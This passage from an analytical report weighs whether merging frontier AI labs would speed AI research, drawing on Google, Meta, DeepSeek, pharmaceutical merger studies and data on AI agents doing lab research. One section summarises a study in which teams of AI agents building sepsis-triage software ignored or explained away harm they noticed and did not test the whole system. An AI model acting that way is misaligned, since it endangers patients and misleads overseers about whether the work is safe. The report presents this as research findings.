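These accounts support two of the main worries about a merger. Coordination took time even in a lab meant to focus on one project, and its leaders were slow to see the importance of coding. This did less damage to the field because Anthropic and OpenAI were separate labs already working on coding. If they had shared Google's priorities, progress in coding would probably have been slower. But nobody knows whether Brain or DeepMind would have recognized the importance of coding sooner if Google had kept them separate.

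After the merger, DeepMind also still had to compete for chips with Google's cloud business, which rents computing power to customers. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, estimated that over 20% of the AI chips Google would ship between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic, one of Gemini's main rivals. A merged lab may still have to compete for compute if its owner can earn more by selling that compute.

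### Who left Google

In May 2026 four leaders of Gemini recorded the conversation in which Dean described his memo. Three of them had left Google by early August. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, went to OpenAI in June. Google had spent more than $2 billion in 2024 on a deal that brought back Shazeer and part of his team, according to eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini* (2026). Dean and Vinyals left to start a company with two other senior researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, joined Anthropic, as did two of his AlphaFold colleagues.

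Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab, and Hassabis became its chairman. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a chance for Hassabis to concentrate on science and the future of AGI. Some staff in London saw it as another loss of independence. Google disputed that and said the lab would keep separate leadership and freedom in research.

Employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures. Rivals were offering large sums, and their shares might soon be worth far more because they planned to go public. People were also worn out and frustrated at being behind. One engineer had worked 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time". Others objected to Google's contract with the Pentagon. Most of these pressures would have existed without the merger, and the best-known people left more than three years after it, so it would be a stretch to attribute all the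 departures to combining the groups.

Google soon recovered from the departures. In early August, Kan and colleagues ranked Gemini eighth or ninth among the world's models and gave Google essentially no chance of reaching the top again. On September 30, Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reports that Google said the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several tests of coding and office work, although Bloomberg's sources said some employees had found it disappointing. Google disputed that report. At the end of 2026, Google again has one of the three strongest families of models.

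### Why the merger's effect is unknown

We can't observe how Google would have done if it had kept its labs apart. It also made other major changes to its AI work around the time of the merger, in response to ChatGPT. It spent far more on chips, gave language models priority over other research, and hired heavily. Its co-founder Sergey Brin came back to work on Gemini. Any of these changes could have produced a competitive model without a merger.

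The merger also doesn't easily explain Google's changing position, since the same merged lab was first in November 2025, perhaps ninth in August 2026 and near the top again by the autumn. Decisions about coding and the size of the next model seem to have mattered more. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger* reported that Pichai told investors catching up required "much larger base models". Building such models depends mainly on compute.

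The people who credit the merger are mostly the executives who arranged or led it. They know far more than outsiders about what the separate groups were doing, but they have a reason to describe the merger as a success. Their most convincing claim is that training two flagship models at once was wasteful. That is little evidence of whether Brain's researchers became more productive from having DeepMind's as colleagues.

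Market success is no better a guide to whether a merger sped up research. Gemini had about 900 million regular users in May 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Google gained many of them while its models were falling behind, because it could put Gemini into products that people already used.

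### Meta hires a new lab

Meta gathered top researchers without merging with another frontier lab. Its Llama 4 models were widely considered disappointing when they came out in April 2025. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then recruited from rival labs. Some offers reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

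Many of the best-paid recruits joined a small core group called TBD Lab. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that he had become more convinced that small teams with a high concentration of talent were best for frontier research. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from the larger unit and spared TBD Lab.

The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, after nine months of rebuilding Meta's training methods and software. The model came close to the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scoring 89.5% on a test of PhD-level science questions against their 92.7% to 94.3%. It beat them all on a hard test of medical conversations, but Meta admitted that it still trailed in coding and long tasks. Meta reported these figures itself, and in 2025 it had used special versions of Llama 4 to improve its published scores.

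*Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Muse Spark 1.1, released in July, beat Google's latest model on Meta's tests of coding and reasoning but trailed the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on at least one coding test. By August, Kan and colleagues judged version 1.2 better than any model Google had available. A year after a humiliating failure, Meta was a serious competitor again, though still behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

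### How much of Meta's recovery came from its new people

Meta claims that its new methods matched the capability of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. But Llama 4 Maverick was a year old by then, and every lab's methods had improved in the meantime. The recruits may therefore not account for the whole gain, which makes it weaker evidence for gathering top researchers.

On the estimates cited earlier, methods improve between threefold and tenfold a year. Ordinary progress would explain the whole tenfold gain at the faster rate, but would leave a factor of about 3.3 unexplained at the slower rate. Maverick was also a weak model for its time. If it needed twice as much compute as a well-designed model released that month, the unexplained factor at the slower rate falls to about 1.7.

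| Ordinary progress over the year | Left to explain if Maverick was typical | Left to explain if Maverick was half as efficient as it should have been |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 5 times | 2 times | 1 time (nothing) |
| 10 times | 1 time (nothing) | Less than nothing |

The claimed tenfold improvement is a minimum, so the remainder could be larger. But the remainder doesn't separate the recruits' own discoveries from what other labs already knew. Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, and DeepSeek had published a method for training such models 15 months earlier. The recruits also brought knowledge from their old labs, which helped Meta but was already in use elsewhere.

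The difference between Llama 4 and Muse Spark seems to have come from people and management, including a new leader with the authority to discard the old software. Compute is unlikely to be the main explanation. Meta already had one of the world's largest collections of AI chips when it trained Llama 4. It has since committed hundreds of billions of dollars to new computing infrastructure, but much of that was still under construction when it trained Muse Spark. Meta changed its staff, leadership and methods at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered most.

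Starting from behind also made fast improvement easier. A lab that is a year behind can improve by adopting what others have shown to work, whereas the leader has to find something new. A company whose last model was unusually bad, partly through bad luck, will also often do better with the next one whatever it changes.

### Unrest around the core group

At least three recruits had resigned by the end of August 2025, and two of them went back to OpenAI after less than a month. Andrew Tulloch, reportedly one of the best-paid employees in the industry, left Meta's TBD Lab in September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that Tulloch had waited to leave until Meta launched a new family of models. The former DeepMind researcher quoted earlier said that OpenAI, in its early years, first tried to imitate DeepMind by hiring famous researchers, who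 all left within about a year, and then succeeded with strong engineers who were willing to work in large groups.

Most of the anger at Meta came from outside TBD Lab. In March 2026 Zuckerberg created a separate unit, Applied AI, to produce training data and help improve the models. Stan (2026) reports in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that it had 6,500 people by June, many of them engineers whom Meta had moved there to label data, and that staff called it "the gulag". In May, Meta laid off about a tenth of its workforce. Klaric (2026) reports in *The Pulse* that infrastructure and product teams lost another 20 to 30% of their engineers to data labelling, and that some lost the only people who understood important systems.

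Meta's models kept improving through all this, which suggests that a small core group can do good research while the organisation around it is in turmoil. But the group depends on others for data and reliable infrastructure, where the damage may take longer to show. A merged lab that favoured a few dozen star researchers could expect similar resentment among the thousands of people who worked for them.

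### A small lab with strong results

DeepSeek came close to the frontier with very few people. Liang Wenfeng, who ran a Chinese hedge fund, founded it in July 2023, and it released its V3 model 17 months later. The V3 technical report lists about 200 contributors, including data labellers and business staff. Meta's AI organisation was much larger, but its Llama 4 model, released more than two months after DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, was disappointing.

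| Lab | What it did | First model close to the leaders | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Merged two strong groups, April 2023 | Gemini Ultra, February 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Hired from rivals, mid-2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 months |
| DeepSeek | Started a new company, July 2023 | V3, December 2024 | 17 months |

DeepSeek took longer than the two giants, but it started with no earlier models and a fraction of their staff. It did have an unusually large number of chips for a company its size, because the hedge fund had bought thousands before the United States restricted their export. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, which excludes earlier experiments and the cost of owning the chips.

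DeepSeek's case shows that 200 people can be enough to get close to the frontier. It doesn't show that small labs usually do better, since nobody counts the small labs that tried and failed. DeepSeek also built on larger labs' work, and small labs would find it harder to keep up with a merged lab that published nothing.

### What happened to drug companies

With only three AI labs to compare, researchers can't separate the effect of a merger from everything else that changed. They have studied far more mergers among drug companies, which also spend heavily on uncertain research and have many patents to count.

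*Mergers and Innovation in Big Pharma* (Ornaghi, 2009) compared large drug companies that merged between 1988 and 2004 with others that did not. Because troubled companies are more likely to merge, the study estimated each company's likelihood of merging from its circumstances and adjusted for it. On average, the merged companies did worse in research spending and patents. Mergers between companies with similar technology did no better than other mergers, which is discouraging for AI labs that expect to gain from merging because they work on the same problems.

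In *How Mergers Affect Innovation* (2019), Justus Haucap, Alexander Rasch and Joel Stiebale studied 65 drug company mergers that the European Commission had examined. They compared the companies involved with similar ones that no merger had affected. Research spending and patenting fell substantially at the merged companies, and by more than 20% within four years at their competitors. Closing duplicate projects could explain some of the fall in patenting at the merged companies, but their competitors had no duplicates to close. Less competition probably gave all of them less reason to invest.

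Patricia Danzon, Andrew Epstein and Sean Nicholson reached a milder conclusion in *Mergers and Acquisitions in the Pharmaceutical and Biotech Industries* (2007). They found that large drug companies tended to merge when their patents were about to expire and they had little to replace them. Companies in that position grew more slowly whether or not they merged. Large companies that merged changed their research spending about as much as large companies in a similar position that did not.

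In *Corporate Innovations and Mergers and Acquisitions* (2014), Jan Bena and Kai Li studied mergers across many US industries from 1984 to 2006. To limit selection bias, they compared completed mergers with bids that had collapsed for reasons unrelated to research. Buyers whose technology already overlapped with the target's obtained more patents after a completed merger. This is probably the fairest comparison of the four, because both groups of buyers wanted to merge. But it measures the buyer's patents, which are limited evidence of whether the two companies discovered more together than they would have apart.

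Like the theoretical models of mergers, the drug studies mostly concern how much companies choose to spend on research. They are better evidence that a merger could lead owners to spend less than that it could make researchers less productive.

### What happened to the inventors

Studies of individual inventors come closer to measuring whether a merger makes people less productive. Srikanth Paruchuri, Atul Nerkar and Donald Hambrick (2006), in *Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core*, tracked the patents of almost 4,000 inventors at acquired drug companies. Inventors generally became less productive when the buyer absorbed their company instead of leaving it separate. Productivity fell most for those who had lost the most standing in the combined company and those whose expertise was furthest from the buyer's. Buyers choose which companies to absorb, so part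 of the difference could reflect the kind of company they chose.

Rahul Kapoor and Kwanghui Lim found a similar fall among chip designers in *The Impact of Acquisitions on the Productivity of Inventors at Semiconductor Firms* (2007), which compared inventors at acquired companies with those at independent companies and at the buyers. The acquired inventors produced fewer patents than those at independent companies, and over time their productivity approached that of the buyer's own inventors. Kapoor and Lim attribute this to weaker incentives and the disruption of established ways of working. If frontier labs are about equally productive, moving towards the buyer's level would make little difference, but a lab with better habits that joined a worse-run one could permanently lose its advantage.

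In both studies, patents are an imperfect measure of how much inventors discovered. A new owner may patent fewer of the same discoveries, or may move a good inventor into management. But patenting fell most among inventors who had lost influence, which a change in patent policy would not easily explain.

### How long the disruption lasts

In *Organizing for Innovation* (2006), Phanish Puranam, Harbir Singh and Maurizio Zollo studied large companies that bought small technology firms. Absorbing a firm made new products less likely at first, but the effect disappeared for later products. After reorganising, Google and Meta each took nine or ten months to produce a competitive model, although training a flagship model takes months even without a reorganisation. Google was still moving teams almost two years after its merger. A merger of AI labs would probably cause a year of serious disruption,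 followed by another year or two of smaller changes.

People who did not choose their new employer are more likely to leave. In *Predictable Exodus*, J. Daniel Kim used US census records to compare workers from acquired high-tech start-ups with similar people the buyer had hired directly. A third of the acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of the direct hires. If a lab of 1,000 people absorbed three others of the same size and their staff left at the same rate as Kim's acquired workers, about 630 more people would leave in the first year than if they had been hired directly, or 16% of the merged lab. The true number might be lower, because start-up employees often dislike large companies and researchers at a frontier lab already work for one. There would also be fewer rivals to join, though some people could found companies, as Dean's group did.

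The relative size of the partners also affects recovery. In *Technological Acquisitions and the Innovation Performance of Acquiring Firms* (2001), Gautam Ahuja and Riitta Katila followed 72 leading chemical companies. Buying a firm with a large stock of patented knowledge raised the buyer's later patenting, but buying one whose stock was large compared with the buyer's own lowered it. Fitting a small firm into a large one is presumably easier than combining two equals, so a merger of four equal labs would be among the harder cases.

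Google and Meta recovered when they had plenty of chips, one clear project and a leader with the authority to choose between competing plans. Google lost ground when its many project leaders disagreed, and it then gave one person the final say. Both companies also started far behind and could copy what had worked at other labs. The leaders of a merged frontier lab could secure enough chips and give one person that authority, but if the four strongest labs merged, they would have no lab ahead of them to copy.

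## What changes when AI agents do much of the research

The mergers at Google and among drug companies combined groups of people. By late 2026, AI agents were doing a growing share of the research at frontier labs. Unlike people, agents won't resign because of a merger, but they need chips to run.

### How much of the work agents do

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the figure from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models rated who had led it.

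OpenAI measures how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. In October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with a rate of 79% for watching training runs for problems but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not come only from better agents.

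OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) comes closer than any of these figures to measuring the agents' share of research labour. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, or about three quarters of all the hours worked. But an hour of an agent's time is probably worth less than an hour of a researcher's. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

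In a survey reported by EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep frontier coding agents. If those answers are right, six people with agents do as much as ten without them, so agents do about 40% of the team's work. At August's level of use, that would make an agent's workday worth roughly a fifth of a person's. The question was hypothetical, and researchers may have imagined losing their least useful colleagues, which would make the agents look more valuable than they are.

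Agents have a much smaller role in choosing what to work on. OpenAI found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, and that people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. This may not last. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

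### What a merger would pool

If agents do most of the coding, monitoring and routine analysis, a merger that combines only the labs' staff mainly adds human judgement. Four times as many people would have ideas and interpret results, but they would share the same chips and therefore the same number of agents. Combining the labs' chips would also add labour, because the merged lab could run more copies of its agents.

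Whether a merger includes chips therefore matters even more when agents do much of the research than when humans do it. Labs now need chips to run the agents, as well as for experiments, final training runs and customers. A lab that gives more chips to agents gets more code and proposals, but has fewer chips left to test them.

Labs can quickly change how they divide their compute. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its new Astra model for security reasons, and compute for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI reported that other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. A merged lab could presumably reassign a former rival's chips in a similar way, though more slowly if its software didn't run on them.

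A merger would also let everyone use the best agents any of the four labs had. Many people can use a trained model at once, just as they can use a research finding. If one lab had much better internal agents than the others, this could be one of the largest immediate gains from merging. The gain would be small if the labs' agents were about equally good, or if each lab could soon buy access to the others' models.

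More agent labour helps less when people remain the bottleneck. Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. If agents do three quarters of the work on a project ten times as fast as people would, and people must do the rest before or after them, the project takes 32.5% of its former time. Quadrupling the number of agents, even if they then finish their part four times as fast, reduces this only to about 27%. The project speeds up by only about a fifth because people's work takes most of the remaining time.

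### How many people a lab would still need

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, offers a model in which better AI first makes research teams larger and then makes them smaller. A laboratory has a leader, whose judgement and attention are fixed, and buys execution, which means all the coding, experiments and other work that carry out the leader's ideas. Its output is

output = C^(1−β) × X^β

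where C is the leader's judgement, X is the amount of execution, and β is between 0 and 1. As AI takes over more tasks, execution becomes cheaper, so the laboratory does more of it. But people do a smaller share of each project. At first the extra projects create more human work than AI removes. Once AI does nearly everything, further automation removes more than the extra projects create.

In Fourie's benchmark case, β is 0.6 and an AI system costs a tenth as much as a person for the same task. For a team whose tasks AI could eventually do in full, the formulas give these results.

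| Share of tasks that AI does | Execution the laboratory buys (no AI = 1) | People working under the leader (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 24 | 4.8 |
| 93% | 88 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

The number of people peaks when AI does about 93% of the tasks. With 316 times as much execution, the lab's output is only about 32 times as high, because the leader still has the same amount of attention.

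The large numbers depend on the laboratory being able to buy as much AI labour as it wants at a constant price. Frontier labs are short of chips, so their research would grow much less and their staff might start to shrink sooner. For the team to shrink at all, almost every task must also be automatable. In the benchmark case, if more than 7.4% of tasks must stay with people, the team grows towards a limit and never shrinks. Fourie ranked thirty fields by how much physical work they involve, as a rough guide to the human share, and put seven below the threshold. Artificial intelligence ranked tenth, above the threshold.

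Fourie's simulations put the median peak for a fully automatable team in early 2027 if researchers adopt AI immediately, or in mid-2028 if adoption takes time. When adoption levels off between 80 and 100% of tasks, teams reach a peak in only half the simulations. Neither stage has appeared in the data yet. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers and found no detectable effect of AI on the number of authors per paper through 2025. Many researchers began using coding agents only around the end of that year, so this result is a weak test of the model.

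The model is useful for analysing a merger because it separates judgement from execution. If four laboratories combine all their execution under one leader, the equation gives 2.3 times the output of one laboratory (4^0.6), down from four times when they were separate. If all four leaders stay and divide the work, output doesn't fall. As AI makes execution cheaper, a merged lab therefore has more to lose from sidelining three of its four research leaders. This assumes that each leader's attention is fixed, but agents that summarise results and reject weak proposals might let a leader direct more work.

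### How many agents a lab can use

A lab with a vast supply of agents still has to find useful work for them. In the standard research equation, with a λ of 0.5, quadrupling the labour doubles the pace of research whether the lab starts with a thousand researchers or a billion. Trammell considers this implausible for very large numbers. If a robot factory brought in every available engineer with today's tools, its productivity still wouldn't double in ten minutes, because people have to find, build and test improvements one after another.

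Trammell therefore limits useful research input in the usual models to the smaller of two quantities: the raw supply of research inputs and "parallelization technology", the means of dividing work, coordinating it and recombining the results. Examples of this technology include software for managing a team of agents and accurate simulators, which let a factory test many changes at once.

Suppose a lab's tools let it use up to 10,000 agents productively. If four labs can run 2,000 agents each, a merged lab can use all 8,000. If they can run 5,000 each, the merged lab can use only 10,000 of its 20,000, twice as many as each lab used alone. If each lab could already run 10,000, the extra agents add nothing.

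Whether separate labs would avoid the limit depends on its cause. If one organisation's software can't coordinate more than 10,000 agents, four labs can use 10,000 each, though some agents will repeat work done at other labs. If the problem has only 10,000 useful tasks at a time, four labs don't help. A merged lab could raise the software limit by adopting the best coordination tools of the four.

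The limit matters most once AI can do all AI research. Better methods would then let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would find even better methods. Trammell describes three possible outcomes, depending on how fast parallelization technology improves. The last column shows what each would mean for a merger.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Progress after full automation | Value of extra agents from a merger |
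|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | Keeps accelerating, as in standard models | The same as in standard models |
| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier | Keeps accelerating, but less quickly | Falls as more agents sit idle |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | May be faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating | Little once the lab reaches the limit |

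Trammell thinks research inputs were usually the scarce quantity in the past, and this is probably still true at frontier labs. According to EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Researchers would be unlikely to increase their use so quickly if they had run out of tasks for agents, though OpenAI noted that some of the rise could come from switching to more expensive models.

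Part of the limit comes from experiments that must happen in order. If a method requires ten week-long experiments, each depending on the one before, it takes ten weeks however many agents the lab has. A merged lab with four times the compute could try four versions at every step and continue with the best, which might lead to a better method or save it from a dead end. But it still couldn't start step six until step five had finished. In Trammell's account, a lab with more compute can run more streams of experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten each stream.

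Researchers have to use early results to decide what to try next, because a lab can't run every possible experiment at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models.

Trammell's proposed test, in which growing groups of agents try to train a small model more efficiently, would help locate the limit. Repeating it with better coordination software would show whether the limit moves. The longer paper behind Trammell's article also suggests looking at past improvements to the same small model. Researchers could have found these improvements simultaneously if they work independently of one another, but probably had to find them in sequence if each works only in combination with earlier ones.

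Training a small model efficiently is an unusually convenient problem because experiments are quick and the score is clear. Agents could probably divide this work among themselves more easily than the work on a flagship model, so the test might overstate how many agents a frontier lab can use.

### What teams of agents do well and badly

Experiments on much smaller teams show which kinds of task gain from more agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. In the second, one agent directed the rest. In the third, all the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined direction and debate. Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, giving each team the same tools and total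 computing budget as a single agent.

| Task | Worst team compared with a single agent | Best team compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information across websites | −35% | +9% |
| Ordinary office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing faults in real software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

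Financial analysis gained most because agents could study regulatory filings, news and other evidence separately and then combine their findings. The steps in Minecraft planning have to happen in order. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. In a team of three, one agent handled the recipe and another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third did necessary work.

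Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Mistakes caused about four times as much extra work in teams that only combined their answers as in teams where one agent checked everyone's contribution, although the difference in how many tasks they completed was much smaller.

A merger might do better than these results suggest. Kim and colleagues divided a fixed budget among the agents, whereas merging labs would each bring their own chips. The models are also at least a year old, and the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team, so small differences in those results could be due to chance. The experiment does show that a lab can waste agents by dividing a job that one agent could do alone.

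*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of AI agents that build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both total use and use per agent rose, a pattern like the one Brooks described for people. But token use measures the cost of running the agents, not the quality of the applications, and building a website is not much like searching for a new training method.

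Agents can also complete their own parts of a project while nobody checks the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a manager agent and eight programmer agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with several Anthropic models.

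With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by software a single agent built. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the problem to agents that kept to their assigned parts. These agents were less likely to test the complete program, and often ignored or explained away harm they noticed. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to combine a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it.

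This experiment measured how teams balanced safety against cost, not how quickly they made discoveries. But a similar failure could occur in a final training run, where many changes that work separately have to work together. If a merged lab gave each change to a different group of agents, it would need someone to test the combination who also had the authority to reject parts of it.

Within AI research, adding agents is therefore most likely to help with small independent experiments, searches through large amounts of evidence, and checks on many training runs at once. It will probably help less with settling the final recipe for a flagship model, or with finding a single fault in a large training run, since each clue determines where to look next.

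### Sharing what the agents know

Agents could remove some of the work that makes human mergers slow. Trammell notes that new copies of a model can start with identical knowledge and instructions, and can share code and experiment records without years of training. In the earlier example, teaching 3,000 people to use another lab's systems took between 9% and 56% of the merged lab's first year. Once someone has written a good guide for agents, every new copy can use it immediately.

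Agents can help people with this too. Several OpenAI teams had held regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments. According to OpenAI, attendance fell in 2026, one team stopped its sessions, and requests in a main technical support channel declined. With an agent's help, a researcher who moved to an unfamiliar codebase after a merger would likewise need less of a colleague's time.

But starting with the same information doesn't keep agents coordinated. Once they work on different tasks, they see different results and must compress what they have learned into messages. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier finding that agents' pictures of their situation overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. Agents may therefore make it easier to join two labs, but help less with running the combined one. They also can't settle which former rival should be in charge.

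Lower coordination costs make large organisations more efficient, but agents also help separate labs learn from one another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models rerun published research using its code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had largely mastered the test fifteen months later. Rival labs rarely publish everything the test provides, so copying a secret method would be much harder. Still, if agents make it quicker to rebuild rivals' methods from papers and products, the spillover share rises and a merger would add less.

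### Many copies of one model

A thousand copies of one model may vary much less in their opinions than a thousand people. Trammell argues that even if every copy of Claude were as intelligent as Einstein, the copies' biases would be closely related. On this view, Einstein and Bohr together might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein. The argument is based on how the models work, not on measurements. However, Trammell expects labs to learn to train teams of agents that are more varied than teams of people.

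A simple calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose n agents each estimate how promising an idea is, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. Averaging their estimates is as accurate as averaging those of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. If ρ is 0.5, 100 copies are worth 1.98 independent judges and 400 copies are worth 1.995. However many copies the lab adds, they never amount to more than two.

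Replacing half of the copies with copies of another lab's model would help much more. If the two models' errors were unrelated, 100 copies of each would be equivalent to almost four independent judges. The models probably do share some errors, because the labs train them on much the same text. If the correlation between agents from different labs were 0.25, the two groups would be equivalent to about 2.6 judges, which is about a third more than any number of copies of one model could provide.

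The calculation applies to judging ideas, where copies tend to make the same mistakes. It applies much less to carrying them out, since 400 agents can monitor four times as many training runs as 100 can. A shared bias also matters little when a small experiment can settle the question. The danger is greatest for ideas that the agents never propose or rank too low for anyone to test.

AI use has already coincided with narrower research in other sciences. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists who used AI published more and led projects earlier, but the range of topics studied shrank by about 5% and scientists' engagement with one another's work fell by 22%. Many of the papers it studied predate today's agents, so similarity among copies of a model can't explain most of the narrowing. AI tools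 may instead draw scientists towards subjects with plenty of data. A frontier lab's agents could similarly favour ideas that are easy to test and score.

On balance, agents strengthen the case for combining compute but weaken the case for putting all research under one model and one leadership. The merged lab would start with four different models and could use all of them to generate and evaluate ideas, so it would lose variety only later, if it trained a single successor. Keeping a second, independently developed model would preserve some of that variety, but it would use part of the compute that the merger was meant to save.

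## A worked estimate: four labs combined into one

The spillover share, the returns exponent and the coordination cost fit into one formula. It compares how fast methods improve at a merged lab with how fast they improve at one of the separate labs.

gain = (1 − c) × (n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × s))^λ

In the formula, n is the number of equal labs that merge, s is the spillover share, λ is the returns exponent and c is the coordination cost. A gain of 1 means no change. The formula is an illustration made for this report, and nobody has tested it against data, so it is more useful for showing which unknowns matter than for predicting the gain.

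A separate lab can use its own research plus a share s of what the other labs find. With four labs and s = 0.5, each lab can use 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5 labs' worth of research. The merged lab can use all four labs' worth, which is 1.6 times as much. Raising 1.6 to the power λ accounts for diminishing returns, and multiplying by 1 − c accounts for the share c that the merged lab loses to coordination.

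If every finding reaches every lab in time (s = 1), each separate lab already has four labs' worth of research. The gain is then 1 − c, so merging can only slow research down. If no findings spread (s = 0), the gain before coordination costs is n^λ, the same as for an isolated lab that quadruples its staff and chips.

### How much coordination would cancel the gain

The middle three columns show the gain for four labs before coordination costs.

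| Spillover share (s) | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | Coordination cost that cancels the gain at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.74 | 2.00 | 2.64 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.45 | 1.68 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.39 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 8% |

Given the evidence on how findings spread, a spillover share between 0.3 and 0.7 is plausible. At 0.5, with λ also at 0.5, the merged lab is 26% faster. If a lab's methods had been improving threefold a year, they would now improve about fourfold, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Without spillovers, the pace would double, so counting them removes about three quarters of the gain.

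Overall AI progress would speed up by less than 26%, because some of it comes from larger training runs. A post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to more training compute. On that split, improving methods 26% faster would make overall progress about 18% faster, not counting any gain from pooling the merged lab's chips for its final training run.

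A coordination loss of 21% would cancel the 26% gain. The middle estimate for that loss was 25%, which would leave the merged lab 5% slower than one of the original labs on its own. But if λ already includes some coordination loss, c should cover only the extra loss from the problems of joining four organisations, such as incompatible code and rival leaders. If that extra loss is 10%, the merged lab is 14% faster.

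Merging only two of the four labs would gain less. The merged lab would have the research of both labs plus half of what the other two find, or three labs' worth, compared with the 2.5 each had before. At λ = 0.5 it would be about 10% faster, and a coordination cost of 9% would cancel that gain.

These thresholds are much lower than the 45 to 62% in the earlier example with 100 projects. In that example, every researcher completed as much work after the merger as before (λ = 1). The separate labs also duplicated many of each other's projects, so they had less to learn from one another.

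### Adding better choice of experiments

The formula assumes that the merged lab chooses its experiments no better than the separate labs did. If the best 100 researchers from all four labs could guide all 4,000 staff, those choices would improve by 27%, based on the taste example. The total gain would then rise from 1.26 to 1.6 (1.26 × 1.27), and coordination costs would have to reach 38%, rather than 21%, to cancel it.

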